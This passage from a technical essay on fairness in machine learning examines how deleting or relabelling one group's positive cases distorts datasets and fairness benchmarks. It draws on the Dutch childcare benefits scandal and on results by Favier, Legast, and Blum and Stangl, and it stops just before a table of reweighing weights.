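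The size of the gap therefore depends on how well the features predict the label. In the running example, the gap in the correct model's average predictions is 0 if the features are useless and 0.2 if they are perfect. Better features make the correct model look more unfair on the unfair variant, and a method that forces the gap to zero there will overcorrect.

Favier and colleagues show that, unless the features are uninformative, the correct model's gap cannot be zero when selection bias has harmed one group and either helped the other or not affected it. When the bias has affected both groups in the same direction, the gap can be zero but is not guaranteed to be.

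The direction of the error depends on who is missing. When Legast and colleagues deleted B's positives and A's negatives, models looked more biased against B on the damaged test data than on the fair data. When they mostly removed people in B with low scores, the remaining members of B were unusually well qualified, so models looked fairer to B by the same measure than they really were.

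## Which real disparities the deletion resembles and which it does not

Deleting B's positives at random models a dataset that is missing some people in B who had good outcomes. Only their group and outcome affected their chance of going missing, and everyone who remains has the right label.

A lender could produce this kind of deletion by accident. Suppose it moves the files of repaid loans to an archive, and a failed backup destroys a random part of the archive at the branch that serves group B. The surviving data would contain all of B's defaults but only some of its repayments. In real cases, though, whatever removes people with good outcomes from a dataset usually also depends on other things about them or affects the labels.

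### The Dutch childcare benefits data

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model to choose which applications for housing and childcare benefits its staff would check by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The model was part of a wider scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal led the Dutch government to resign in 2021.

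Favier and colleagues suggest that the training data may have selection bias, which they trace to a register of suspected fraud that relied on tips from the public. If the favourable label is "correct application", Dutch nationals are group A and everyone else is group B. The missing records are then those of Dutch nationals with incorrect applications whom nobody reported, so they are A's negatives rather than B's positives. The gap between the groups can be just as large, but a correct model would have to lower its estimates for A and leave those for B unchanged.

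The register also contained wrong labels. *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes half a million fraud signals about at least 244,273 people. When an investigation cleared someone, staff often failed to record it, so the suspicion stayed on file. One employee said in an account published by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) that staff disbelieved nine in ten tips but logged them all.

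The register may not have been the main source of training data. The Dutch finance ministry told parliament that the model initially learned mostly from applications that staff had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). These labels had problems too, because staff sometimes wrongly reduced a benefit when documents had not arrived or the office had not filed them properly. Some correct applications therefore probably entered the data as incorrect.

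Later versions of the model were also trained on applications that the model itself had selected. This kind of feedback can entrench a bias, because the new data comes from people the model already rates as high-risk. But according to the ministry, the nationality indicator lost predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The tax administration removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019.

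Another indicator was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. A government review, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect, presumably because people who move to the Netherlands as adults get their numbers later. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, often from people who were single, had low incomes and did not have Dutch nationality. Random deletion reproduces, at most, the missing records in this case.

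### Wrong labels at the same gap

Relabelling 200 of B's 500 positives as negative also produces a gap of 0.2, as noted earlier. If the researcher picks the 200 at random, each positive case has a 60% chance of keeping its label, so every probability in B is multiplied by 0.6. Deletion multiplies the odds instead, which gives different results:

| Original probability | After deleting 286 positives | After relabelling 200 positives |
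|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The two columns are almost the same for probabilities of 0.5 and below, but differ sharply above that. Relabelling lowers the probabilities of near-certain positives most, and leaves nobody in B above 0.6. If a model learns these probabilities perfectly and accepts everyone above 0.5, people in B need an original probability above 0.83 to be accepted after relabelling, compared with 0.7 after deletion.

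In evaluation, relabelling also makes a perfect classifier look inaccurate, while deletion makes it look unfair.

The best-known natural example of label bias is an American health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined this commercial program, which health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

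Costs can understate need even when no patients are missing from the data, so adding records would not fix the problem. Random relabelling does not model this exactly either, because it is equally likely to change any of B's positives, while costs probably understate need most for the patients with the worst access to care.

The same injustice can appear as label bias in one dataset and selection bias in another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* cites American crime data, which are biased against Black people because the police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. Suppose someone in a lightly policed area commits an offence and isn't arrested. A study that follows a fixed list of released prisoners would wrongly label that person "did not reoffend", while a dataset of arrests would leave them out.

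### Other ways a gap can arise or disappear

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, divide the biases that affect datasets into four basic types:

- Historical bias: group membership has affected people's real circumstances or outcomes when in principle it should not have.
- Measurement bias: the data contain a stand-in for the quantity of interest, and the stand-in is distorted for one group.
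- Representation bias: the people in the data are not representative of the population.
- Omitted variable bias: a relevant feature is missing, and the model relies on other features that are related to group membership.

Deleting B's positives is a form of representation bias, and relabelling them is a form of measurement bias. The table compares both with other mechanisms.

| What happens to group B | B's base rate in the data | Chance of a positive label for given features |
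|---|---|---|
| Positives go missing at random | Falls | Odds fall by a constant factor |
| Positives become negatives at random | Falls | Probability falls by a constant factor |
| People go missing at random | Stays the same on average | Stays the same |
| Weaker candidates stay away | Rises | Stays the same or rises |
| Past disadvantage leaves B with weaker features | Is lower than A's | Can be the same as in A |
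| Only people accepted earlier have a known outcome | Can rise or fall | Stays the same if the decisions used only recorded features |

Baumann and colleagues note that random loss of people from B cannot create a disparity by itself, although it can make an existing one worse. The loss leaves a model with fewer examples of B to learn from, but those examples are not misleading.

The self-selection that Legast and colleagues model can even reverse the gap. If the 286 missing people in B were all negatives, B's base rate would be 0.7, compared with 0.5 for A. The data would then seem to favour B, even though people in B had been discouraged from applying. A method that equalised the two rates would reduce B's share of positive predictions.

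Unequal past opportunity can create a gap between groups even when no one is missing from the data and no label is wrong. Suppose that poor schooling leaves only a fifth of B with strong records, compared with half of A, and that people with the same records repay their loans at the same rate in both groups. With the repayment rates used earlier, two thirds for strong records and one third for weak ones, B's base rate is 0.4 and the gap is 0.1. Because no positives were deleted from this dataset, adding some to B would make a model overestimate how many people in B will repay today.

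Baumann and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell unequal opportunity from faulty measurement. In their example, a university relies on scores from the SAT, an American admissions test, and one group scores lower. The scores may accurately measure skills that the group had less chance to develop, or they may understate the group's skills. The score gap can be the same in both cases. If the test is faulty, a better one could supply the correct measurement. If the skills really differ, no dataset records the fair outcome, because it is what would have happened under equal opportunity.

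Proxies, features that reveal group membership, can carry any of these distortions into a model that does not use the group attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures their strength by training a second classifier to predict the group from the other features. A proxy such as a neighbourhood column may add no unfairness until positive examples from group B are missing from the data.

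Earlier decisions also determine which outcomes are recorded, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a university that knows the grades only of the students it admitted. As with the deletion, the data lack outcomes for some people in B who would have done well, but they also lack outcomes for people who would have done badly.

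Suppose the university admitted every applicant from A but only those with strong records from B. With the same rates as in the loan example, the recorded base rate would be 0.67 in B and 0.5 in A, so B would look better even though it faced the higher bar. The data would still give the right chance of success for people in B with strong records, but would contain no information about those with weak records. The problem is worse if admissions staff also used unrecorded impressions from interviews, because admitted students could then differ from rejected ones with the same recorded features. Rateike and colleagues add that grades may be a biased measure of potential, in which case the data have both label bias and selection bias.

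### Which of B's positives are missing

Even when the missing people are all positives, a lot depends on which ones they are. Take the 1,000 people in B, half with strong records and half with weak ones. There are 333 positives in the strong half and 167 in the weak half. A researcher deletes 286 positives in one of three ways: at random, starting with strong records, or starting with weak records. B's base rate is 0.3 and the gap is 0.2 every time, but the data teach a model very different things:

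| Positives deleted | Chance of a positive label, strong records | Chance of a positive label, weak records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 286 at random | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 286, strong records first | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 286, weak records first | 0.56 | 0 |

Deleting the strong records first reverses the ranking within B, so a model learns that people in B with strong records are worse risks than those with weak ones. This could happen in a lender's data if a competitor attracted B's best customers. A single correction for the whole group cannot repair the reversal, because it would leave the order within B unchanged.

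When the weak records are deleted first, a classifier that accepts everyone above 0.5 still accepts the strong half and rejects the weak half, as it would have before the deletion. Its decisions stay the same even though the gap in labels is as large as in the other cases. Something similar could happen if an office recorded borderline successes for A but not for B.

Random deletion falls between these extremes. It preserves the ranking but moves the strong half below the cut-off. A test based on random deletion is therefore weak evidence about a natural gap of the same size unless there is reason to think the missing positives are typical of B's positives.

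### Whether data can reveal their own history

Someone who finds a gap in ordinary data might hope to work out from the data what caused it. Favier and colleagues prove that the size of the gap is no help if the only assumption is that the groups had equal base rates before selection. For each group, divide the keep rate for positives by the keep rate for negatives and call the result the keep ratio. Selection could have produced the observed base rates whenever:

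A's odds in the data / B's odds in the data = A's keep ratio / B's keep ratio

Some set of keep rates always satisfies this equation, so selection bias can explain any gap in base rates. In the version of Adult described in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, so men's odds are about 3.5 times women's. If the true base rates were equal, losing 72% of the high-earning women and nobody else from the census extract would produce this gap. Such a loss is implausible given what is known about the census, but the observed base rates alone cannot rule it out.

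Random relabelling is easier to exclude because it caps the chance that anyone in B has a recorded positive label. Suppose B's recorded base rate is 0.3, but some people in B have features that give them a 95% chance of a recorded positive label. Relabelling can then have hidden at most 5% of B's positives, so B's original base rate was at most about 0.32 and could not have been 0.5.

Selection bias becomes testable if we assume instead that, in the fair world, two people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whichever group they belong to. Selection multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by that group's keep ratio. For people with the same features, dividing A's odds by B's cancels the original odds and leaves only the two keep ratios. Favier and colleagues therefore conclude that the odds ratio must be the same for every set of features.

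The three deletions above show how the check works, assuming A has the same mix of strong and weak records that B had originally. Only random deletion passes, because A's odds are then 2.33 times B's for both kinds of record. When the strong records are deleted first, the ratio is 7 for strong records and 1 for weak ones. When the weak records are deleted first, it is about 1.6 for strong records and infinite for weak ones.

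Favier and colleagues illustrate the check with an invented table of men and women with different degrees. These are the odds recomputed from its counts:

| Degree | Men, positive and negative | Women, positive and negative | Men's odds | Women's odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Master's | 30 and 40 | 10 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
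| Doctorate | 10 and 10 | 20 and 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Men's odds are 1.5 times women's at every level of education where the ratio can be calculated, so the table is consistent with selection bias. One explanation is that only two thirds of the women's positives were kept and 15 are missing. Restoring them would give women the same odds as men at each level of education. It would also raise women's base rate from 0.3 to 0.39, just short of the men's 0.4, because the two groups have different mixes of degrees. Assuming equal base rates instead would give a keep rate of 0.64 and restore about 17 women. The two assumptions give similar results here, but the choice could matter more if the groups had very different features.

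In a second invented table, the ratios are 1 for bachelor's degrees, 4 for master's degrees and 1 for doctorates. No single pair of keep ratios can produce that pattern. Selection may have depended on the degree, or men and women with the same degree may have had different chances to begin with. The check cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The check also needs a lot of data. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that it requires complete knowledge of the probabilities in the biased data. Each combination of degree and sex in the second table contains only 30 people, so ratios as uneven as 1, 4 and 1 would arise by chance roughly one time in eight even if the true ratio were constant.

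Deletion and relabelling can also be hard to tell apart. If relabelling had changed some of the women's positive labels to negative in the first table, their probabilities would be a constant fraction of the men's, whereas under deletion their odds would be. The fractions for probabilities are almost equal, at 0.78 for master's degrees and 0.80 for doctorates. The two explanations differ clearly only when the data include people who are very likely to have a positive label, and this table has none.

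A dataset can pass the check even when no one is missing from it. Logistic regression with a group term and no interactions between group and features assumes a constant odds ratio. If an employer's discrimination halved women's odds of promotion at every level of qualification, the data would pass even if they included every employee and every label was accurate. Outside records could distinguish the two cases. For example, comparing the number of promoted women in the dataset with the number on the payroll could show whether any are missing.

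## What it means to call the original data fair and the model repaired

Nobody can prove from a dataset alone that it is fair, so a researcher who uses the original dataset as an answer key has to assume that it is. Legast and colleagues state two parts of this assumption: the people in the original dataset are representative of a fair world, and each of them has the label they deserve. In choosing their datasets, they also rely on near-equal base rates being good evidence for both parts.

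### What the fair-world assumption requires

Two of Legast and colleagues' datasets come from online university courses. Men make up 82% of the students on the science and technology course. If less qualified women stayed away, as in the self-selection described earlier, the women on the course are unusually able and the sample does not represent a fair world. When cleaning the data, they also removed the earlier record of any student who had repeated a course, so someone who failed and then passed appears only as a pass.

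The labels are open to question too. A pass or distinction counts as positive, and a fail or withdrawal counts as negative. A student who withdrew because of illness has the same label as one who failed the exam. The label correctly records who completed the course, but it is a misleading measure of ability.

Near-equal base rates do not settle either question. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in B are qualified, compared with 500 in A, but whoever recorded the outcomes wrongly marked one in six of B's qualified people as negative. B then has 500 positive labels and a base rate of 0.5, the same as A. Missing people can hide the same difference. If every label is right but 200 of B's 600 qualified people are missing from the data, 400 of the remaining 800 are positive and the base rate is again 0.5.

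Two groups can also have equal base rates even when similar people are treated unequally. In the earlier example, half of A have strong records, and the chance of a positive label is two thirds with a strong record and one third with a weak one. Suppose three quarters of B have strong records, and the chance of a positive label is 60% with a strong record and 20% with a weak one. B's base rate is still 0.5, even though people in B are less likely to have a positive label than people in A with the same records.

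Unequal base rates don't prove that data are unfair either. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) points out that 99% of breast cancer occurs in women, so a fair diagnostic system should reflect that difference. But when a gap in college admission exam scores reflects unequal opportunities, as in the earlier SAT example, someone who wants to correct that injustice may reasonably assume equal base rates.

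Researchers have names for these assumptions. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker wants to measure, such as ability, from the features recorded in the data. It calls the belief that the two are essentially the same "what you see is what you get", and treats it as an axiom. The rival worldview, "we're all equal", holds that the groups do not differ in the underlying qualities, whatever the data show. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that these qualities typically can't be measured, so either view has to be assumed.

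The fair-world assumption takes both views to be true of the original dataset. If they are, the recorded base rates will be equal apart from chance. But equal base rates do not imply that either view is true. In the case of the 600 qualified people, both are false and the base rates still match.

### How researchers choose a fair original

These are the four original datasets that Legast and colleagues use. In all of them, males are the disadvantaged group.

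| Original dataset | People | Share who are male | Overall base rate | Gap in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (Portuguese school records) | 649 | 41% | 0.85 | 0.057 |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | 50% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Online science and technology course | 7,040 | 82% | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | 12% | 0.49 | 0.026 |

Legast and colleagues left the Student dataset out of their comparison of fairness methods because they judged its groups not equal enough. They suggest that the gap in pass rates is a form of historical bias that leads girls to do better at school. But the statistical case for treating Student differently is weak. If boys and girls came from populations with identical pass rates, a sample of this size would show a gap at least this large about one time in 20, compared with about one in ten and one in seven for the two online courses, which they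 kept.

StudentBalanced, the balanced version mentioned earlier, was made by deleting 117 girls who had passed. Unfair variants are created in the same way, and here the keep rate for girls' positive labels is 0.65. The deletion multiplies every girl's odds of passing by 0.65, so a model that learns the new probabilities and accepts everyone above 0.5 will reject girls whose original chance of passing was below 61%. If the girls' higher pass rate was genuine, StudentBalanced is itself an unfair variant, with girls as the disadvantaged group. If the gap came from bias against boys, deleting girls evened out the totals without correcting any boy's record.

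Whether the same school records count as fair also depends on which attribute a researcher examines and which differences they accept. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, treated girls as the group to protect and found little or no bias by sex on the most common measures. But when they compared students aged 18 or over with younger ones, a model trained without any correction had a substantial demographic parity gap in its predictions. They add that older students have often failed before, which many people would consider a legitimate reason to predict a lower mark.

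Legast and colleagues acknowledge that real data may contain some bias, but they argue that the test still measures the difference between a given baseline and a damaged version of it. They also say they are not trying to settle what should count as fair.

This defence works for the narrow claim that a method has undone the deletion if it recovers the predictions that the original dataset supports, whether or not that dataset was just. But the score can't show that the resulting decisions are fair. In the case of the 600 qualified people, a method that reproduced the original labels exactly would score 100% while rejecting 100 qualified people in B, whereas a method that identified all 600 would score only 90% in that group.

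The defence also assumes that any bias already in the original data does not interact with the deletion. This may be false, because Legast and colleagues found that removing boys at random amplified the effect of the small gap in the Student dataset.

### Four standards of repair

Even with an agreed original dataset, a researcher could judge a repaired model by any of four standards:

- Parity on the variant: among the people left after the deletion, the model accepts equal shares of A and B.
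- Parity on the original test data: the model accepts equal shares of A and B among people whose data the researcher left alone.
- Agreement with the original labels: the model's predictions match the labels in that same test data.
- Agreement with the original model: the model makes the same predictions as one trained on the original dataset.

Someone who has only the damaged data can check only for parity on that data, which can be badly misleading. If the features identify positive cases perfectly, the correct model has the apparent gap of 0.2 described earlier. To match A's 50%, a model has to accept 357 of the 714 people left in B, so even if it accepts all 214 positives, it must also accept 143 negatives.

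On the original data, the same rule also accepts the 286 positives that the researcher deleted, so it accepts 643 of the 1,000 people in B, or 64%, compared with 50% of A. The correction that removed a gap of 0.2 on the variant has created a gap of 0.14 in B's favour on the original. The rule classifies only 86% of B correctly, whereas an uncorrected model with perfect features would have classified everyone correctly.

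Real features are less informative, so correction can help more. The next table uses the earlier example in which half of each group have strong records. The original model accepts everyone with a strong record, while an uncorrected model trained on the variant rejects everyone in B. Every rule in the table accepts the strong half of A, and the gaps are calculated from predictions.

| Rule for group B | Gap on the variant | Gap on the original data | Matches original labels in B | Matches original model in B |
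|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone (uncorrected model) | 0.50 against B | 0.50 against B | 50% | 50% |
| Accept strong records (original model) | 0.07 against B | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| Accept strong records and 12% of weak ones | 0 | 0.06 in B's favour | 65% | 94% |
| Accept a random half | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The rule that accepts 12% of the weak records achieves parity on the variant but overshoots it on the original data. It is still much closer to the original model than the uncorrected model is, so over-correction can partly repair the damage.

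The random rule has no gap on either dataset, yet it matches the original labels no better than rejecting everyone. Parity alone therefore does not show whether a model accepts the right people, even on undamaged data.

Agreement with the original labels is a better guide, but the score should be compared with the best possible score, which is 67% in this example because the features don't determine the label. A method that scores 65% has recovered almost everything it could, but a researcher who didn't also train a model on the original dataset might think the method had failed.

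The last two standards can conflict as well. Two models can each be right about 80% of people and still disagree about up to 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. A corrected model could also match the original labels better than the original model does, particularly if the original model is poor, and would then lose marks for differing from the original model where that model is wrong.

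Favier and colleagues define fairness as accuracy in the fair world, which corresponds to agreement with the original labels. Legast and colleagues consider a method ideal if it restores or improves the original model's score on every measure. This criterion compares only overall scores, so it can't show whether a corrected model reached the same score by accepting different people.

Agreement with the original model is the closest measure of repair as defined earlier, which means recovering the predictions that the original dataset supports. Complete agreement is rarely realistic, because two models trained on the original dataset with different random seeds will also disagree about some people. Their level of agreement is a sensible upper limit.

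### Why the test rows have to come first

Every standard except parity on the variant needs test rows that still have all their positive cases. If a researcher deletes some of B's positives before splitting the data, B's base rate is about 0.3 in the test rows too. With perfect features, the correct model then has the same apparent gap of 0.2 and the model that wrongly accepts 143 negatives has no gap, so a researcher comparing the two on demographic parity would choose the wrong model.

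Putting the deleted people back after the split doesn't solve the problem. A test set with 30% of the variant has about 64 positives and 150 negatives from B. Adding the 286 deleted positives raises B's base rate in the test set to 0.7.

Testing on the entire original dataset creates a different problem. The training data includes everyone from B except the 286 deleted people, all of whom are positive. A model that had memorised its training cases would do well on those cases and badly on the deleted people, so memorisation would look like unfairness to B.

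For selection bias, Legast and colleagues divide each dataset into five parts. They reserve one for testing and another for methods that adjust a trained model. Rows that a method uses for tuning should have the same deletions as the training rows. Otherwise, the method can use information from the original data that the deletions were meant to remove.

### Why the fairness–accuracy trade-off can vanish

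Scoring models on the original data instead of the variant can also change whether fairness appears to reduce accuracy. In the table above, the uncorrected model rejects everyone in B, and the rule with parity on the variant accepts those with strong records and 12% of the rest. Parity lowers accuracy in B from 70% to 62% on the variant's labels but raises it from 50% to 65% on the original labels. The models are the same in both comparisons, so the trade-off comes entirely from the data used to score them.

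In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), whose experiments helped start this line of work, Wick, Panda and Tristan criticise researchers for a "modeling-evaluating dualism", which means taking label bias seriously when designing a fair model and then ignoring it when evaluating the model. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar reversal on real data with both biased and unbiased labels. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), Cooper and Abrams go further, arguing that if past unfairness shaped the labels, accuracy partly measures agreement with that unfairness. Setting fairness against accuracy then means setting fairness against unfairness, which they argue is tautological.

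In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) also make this argument mathematically. They prove that if a classifier satisfies equal opportunity but is less accurate than it could be on biased data, there are always ideal distributions of the data on which the same classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible.

Because such distributions always exist, whatever the data look like, their existence is no evidence that any of them describes a fair version of the real world. Dutta and colleagues also assume from the start that there is no trade-off in the underlying qualities the data are supposed to measure.

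Critics can make the same objection to the deletion test: by choosing an original dataset with equal base rates, the researcher has assumed the trade-off away. A theorem makes this precise. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ gap in base rates

The theorem holds because each wrong prediction can move a group's share of positive predictions away from its base rate by only one person. In the running example's variant, the base rates differ by 0.2. If the shares of positive predictions are equal, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group must have an error rate of 0.1 or more. With perfect features, the rule that accepts 143 negatives out of 714 people reaches this minimum sum, with an error rate of 0.2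 in B and none in A. On the original dataset the base rates are equal, so the theorem doesn't require any errors.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) make this choice explicit in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They define a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which a protected attribute such as race has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Base rates in that world are equal by design. They say this is justified if real-world differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

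The researchers applied the idea to 83,808 mortgage applications in Wisconsin from 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. They used two methods to adjust the data towards the fictitious world. Models trained and tested on the original records had a demographic parity gap of 0.19 in their predictions. After either adjustment the gap was about 0.01, and the models ranked applicants almost as well as before. But the researchers had adjusted the test data as well as the training data, and nobody knows what the approvals would have been in a fair world. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can remove the gap, but it can't show that all of the gap was unjust.

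The objection is strong, but the trade-off can remain even when base rates are equal. Suppose that 60% of B have features that give them a 55% chance of a positive label, and the other 40% have a 42.5% chance. B's base rate is 0.5, the same as A's, but the most accurate classifier accepts 60% of B. If it accepts 50% of A, making it accept the same share of B lowers its accuracy on B by one percentage point. An experiment on an original dataset with equal base rates can therefore still find a trade-off, so the absence of one is partly a result and not only an assumption.

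Not every case without a trade-off depends on a fair baseline, either. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. It describes this work as an emerging line of research that goes against the prevailing view.

Cooper and Abrams recommend that researchers vary their moral assumptions, as they would their mathematical ones, and check whether the conclusions change. For a deletion test, researchers would also need to use an original dataset whose base rates differ for reasons they accept. Suppose that B's original base rate is 0.4 and A's is 0.5, and the deletion lowers B's to 0.3. A method that achieves parity on the original data accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in B, at least 100 of them wrongly. If B's original base rate had been 0.5,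 500 would have been the right number to accept. Tests that use only originals with equal base rates therefore favour methods that aim for equal rates.

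## Which methods can undo the deletion in theory

In the main theoretical result on repair, Blum and Stangl prove that training on the unfair variant under an equal opportunity constraint can, under some conditions, produce exactly the best classifier for the original population. Other fairness constraints fail in the same setting, and some simpler corrections succeed without any constraint.

### Blum and Stangl's model

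Before the deletion, group B makes up a share r of the population and group A makes up the rest. Each group has its own best classifier, which makes as few errors as the features allow. The two classifiers may use different rules, but each accepts the same share p of its group. A person's true label differs from the decision of their group's best classifier with probability η, regardless of anything else about that person. This probability is called label noise, although the labels are correct. It measures how much of the outcome the features cannot predict.

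Both groups have the same p and η, so they also have the same base rate, p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. The deletion then works as described earlier, with keep rate β.

The earlier example with strong and weak records fits this model. Half the people in each group have strong records, so p is 0.5. Two thirds of people with strong records and one third of people with weak ones have positive labels, so η is 1/3. The groups are the same size, so r is 0.5.

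Blum and Stangl give each group its own classifier because, if one rule were best for both groups, a researcher could learn it from A's undamaged data and ignore B's.

### When ordinary training rejects everyone in B

As shown earlier, ordinary training rejects everyone in B once negatives outnumber positives among the people whom the best classifier accepts. The deletion leaves (1 − η)β positives for every η negatives among these people, so this happens when:

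β < η / (1 − η)

Blum and Stangl illustrate this with η and β both equal to 1/3, where the limit is 1/2. If B starts with 1,000 people, deletion leaves the strong half with 111 positives and 167 negatives, and the weak half with 56 positives and 333 negatives. On this data, accepting only people with strong records makes 223 errors, while rejecting everyone makes 167. On the original dataset, accepting only people with strong records makes 333 errors, and rejecting everyone makes 500.

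When p is 0.5, the limit means that ordinary training fails once the gap in labels exceeds 0.5 − η. With a gap of 0.2, ordinary training keeps the right decisions if the best classifier is more than 70% accurate and rejects everyone in B if that classifier is less accurate.

### What an equal opportunity constraint can recover

An equal opportunity constraint restricts training to classifiers with equal true positive rates in groups A and B on the unfair variant. The best classifier meets this constraint because random deletion does not change its true positive rates. A classifier that rejects everyone in B meets it only by also rejecting all of A's positives, which causes many errors in A.

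Blum and Stangl prove that constrained training returns the best classifier if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The condition compares the numbers of positives and negatives among the people whom the best classifier accepts. In A, the positives exceed the negatives by 1 − 2η. In B, the difference after the deletion is (1 − η)β − η, which may be negative. The condition requires the sum of these differences, weighted by group size, to be positive, so A's surplus of positives has to outweigh any shortage in B.

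Suppose η is 0.4, so that 60% of people with strong records and 40% of people with weak ones have positive labels. Before the deletion, each group has 500 people with strong records. In A, 300 of them are positive and 200 are negative. With a gap of 0.2, the deletion leaves B with 129 positives and 200 negatives among people with strong records. The two groups together then have 429 positives and 400 negatives, so the condition holds and the constraint restores the original decisions. With a gap of 0.3, B has only 75 such positives, and the total is 375 positives and 400 negatives. The condition fails, and constrained training rejects everyone in both groups, whereas ordinary training would still accept the people in A with strong records.

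The next table shows the largest gap in labels that each approach can recover from when p is 0.5. "Any" means any gap below 0.5.

| Label noise η | Ordinary training | Equal opportunity, B is half the population | Equal opportunity, B is a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | Any | Any |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | Any | Any |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | Any | Any |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Any |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

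The constraint works better when B is small, because A's data then carries more weight. It also works without the researcher knowing the keep rate.

Blum and Stangl's proof starts with any pair of classifiers that satisfies the constraint on the unfair variant. Each may reject people whom the best classifier accepts, accept people whom it rejects, or do both. A classifier that does both can always be improved. When η is 1/3, two people with weak records include as many positives on average as one person with a strong record, and the deletion does not change that ratio. Accepting one more person with a strong record and two fewer with weak ones therefore keeps the true positive rate the same but removes one false positive on average. Repeating the swap leaves each classifier with only one kind of mistake.

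Equal true positive rates then require both classifiers to make the same kind of mistake to the same extent. The total number of errors changes linearly with that extent, so it must be lowest at one end of the range. That leaves three candidates: the best classifier, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. The condition ensures that the best classifier makes fewer errors than rejecting everyone. Accepting everyone cannot give the fewest errors when only B's positives are missing, because negatives outnumber positives among people with weak records in both groups.

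An equalized odds constraint succeeds under the same condition as equal opportunity. Every classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so if training picks the best classifier from the larger set, it also picks it from the smaller one. Rejecting everyone satisfies equalized odds too, so both constraints fail in the same cases.

### Why demographic parity and calibration fail

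A demographic parity constraint can fail even when the features predict the labels perfectly, as in Blum and Stangl's example where p and β are both 0.5. The best classifier accepts half of A but only a third of the people left in B, so it violates the constraint.

Blum and Stangl conclude that the constraint makes a classifier accept too many people in B. With noisier labels, it can instead make a classifier reject too many people in A. In the example with strong and weak records and a gap of 0.2, the best classifier accepts 50% of A and 43% of the people left in B. Raising B's share to 50% would mean accepting 48 people with weak records, which would add about 31 errors. Lowering A's share to 43% means rejecting 67 people with strong records, which adds only about 22. The constraint therefore restores the original decisions for B but makes those for A worse.

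In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Blum and Stangl also examine calibration, which requires people who receive the same prediction to be equally likely to have a positive label, whichever group they belong to. They find that a calibration constraint can amplify the effect of the deletion and do more harm than making no correction.

In the running example, people in A with strong records have a 67% chance of a positive label, but nobody in what remains of B has a chance above 46%. The only classifiers that satisfy the constraint here accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. They satisfy it because the two groups never receive the same prediction. Of these two classifiers, the one that accepts all of A and rejects all of B makes fewer errors.

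### Correcting the data or the cut-off directly

A researcher who knows the keep rate β can undo the deletion without a constraint by giving each of B's remaining positives a weight of 1/β. In the running example the weight is 7/3, so 214 positives count as about 500. On average, the weighted error equals the error on the original dataset, so a learning algorithm with enough data finds the original classifier. This works for any pattern of noise, as long as the deletion was random.

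Another option is to train on the unfair variant and lower B's cut-off. The deletion turns a probability of 0.5 into β/(1 + β), which is 0.30 when the keep rate β is 3/7. A cut-off of 0.30 in B therefore restores the original decisions. People in B with strong records now have a probability of 0.46 and pass, while those with weak records have 0.18 and do not. Favier and colleagues show that converting biased scores back into fair ones always amounts to choosing a separate cut-off for each group.

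Someone who does not know the keep rate can work it out by comparing the groups, but only by assuming they started with equal base rates. Suppose B's original base rate was 0.4 and the deletion lowered it to 0.3. The true keep rate is 0.64, but a comparison with A still gives 3/7. A weight of 7/3 would raise the odds of everyone in B to 1.5 times their original value, so the model would accept people whose original probability was 0.4.

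Standard reweighing does not restore the original probabilities. In the running example, it gives these weights:

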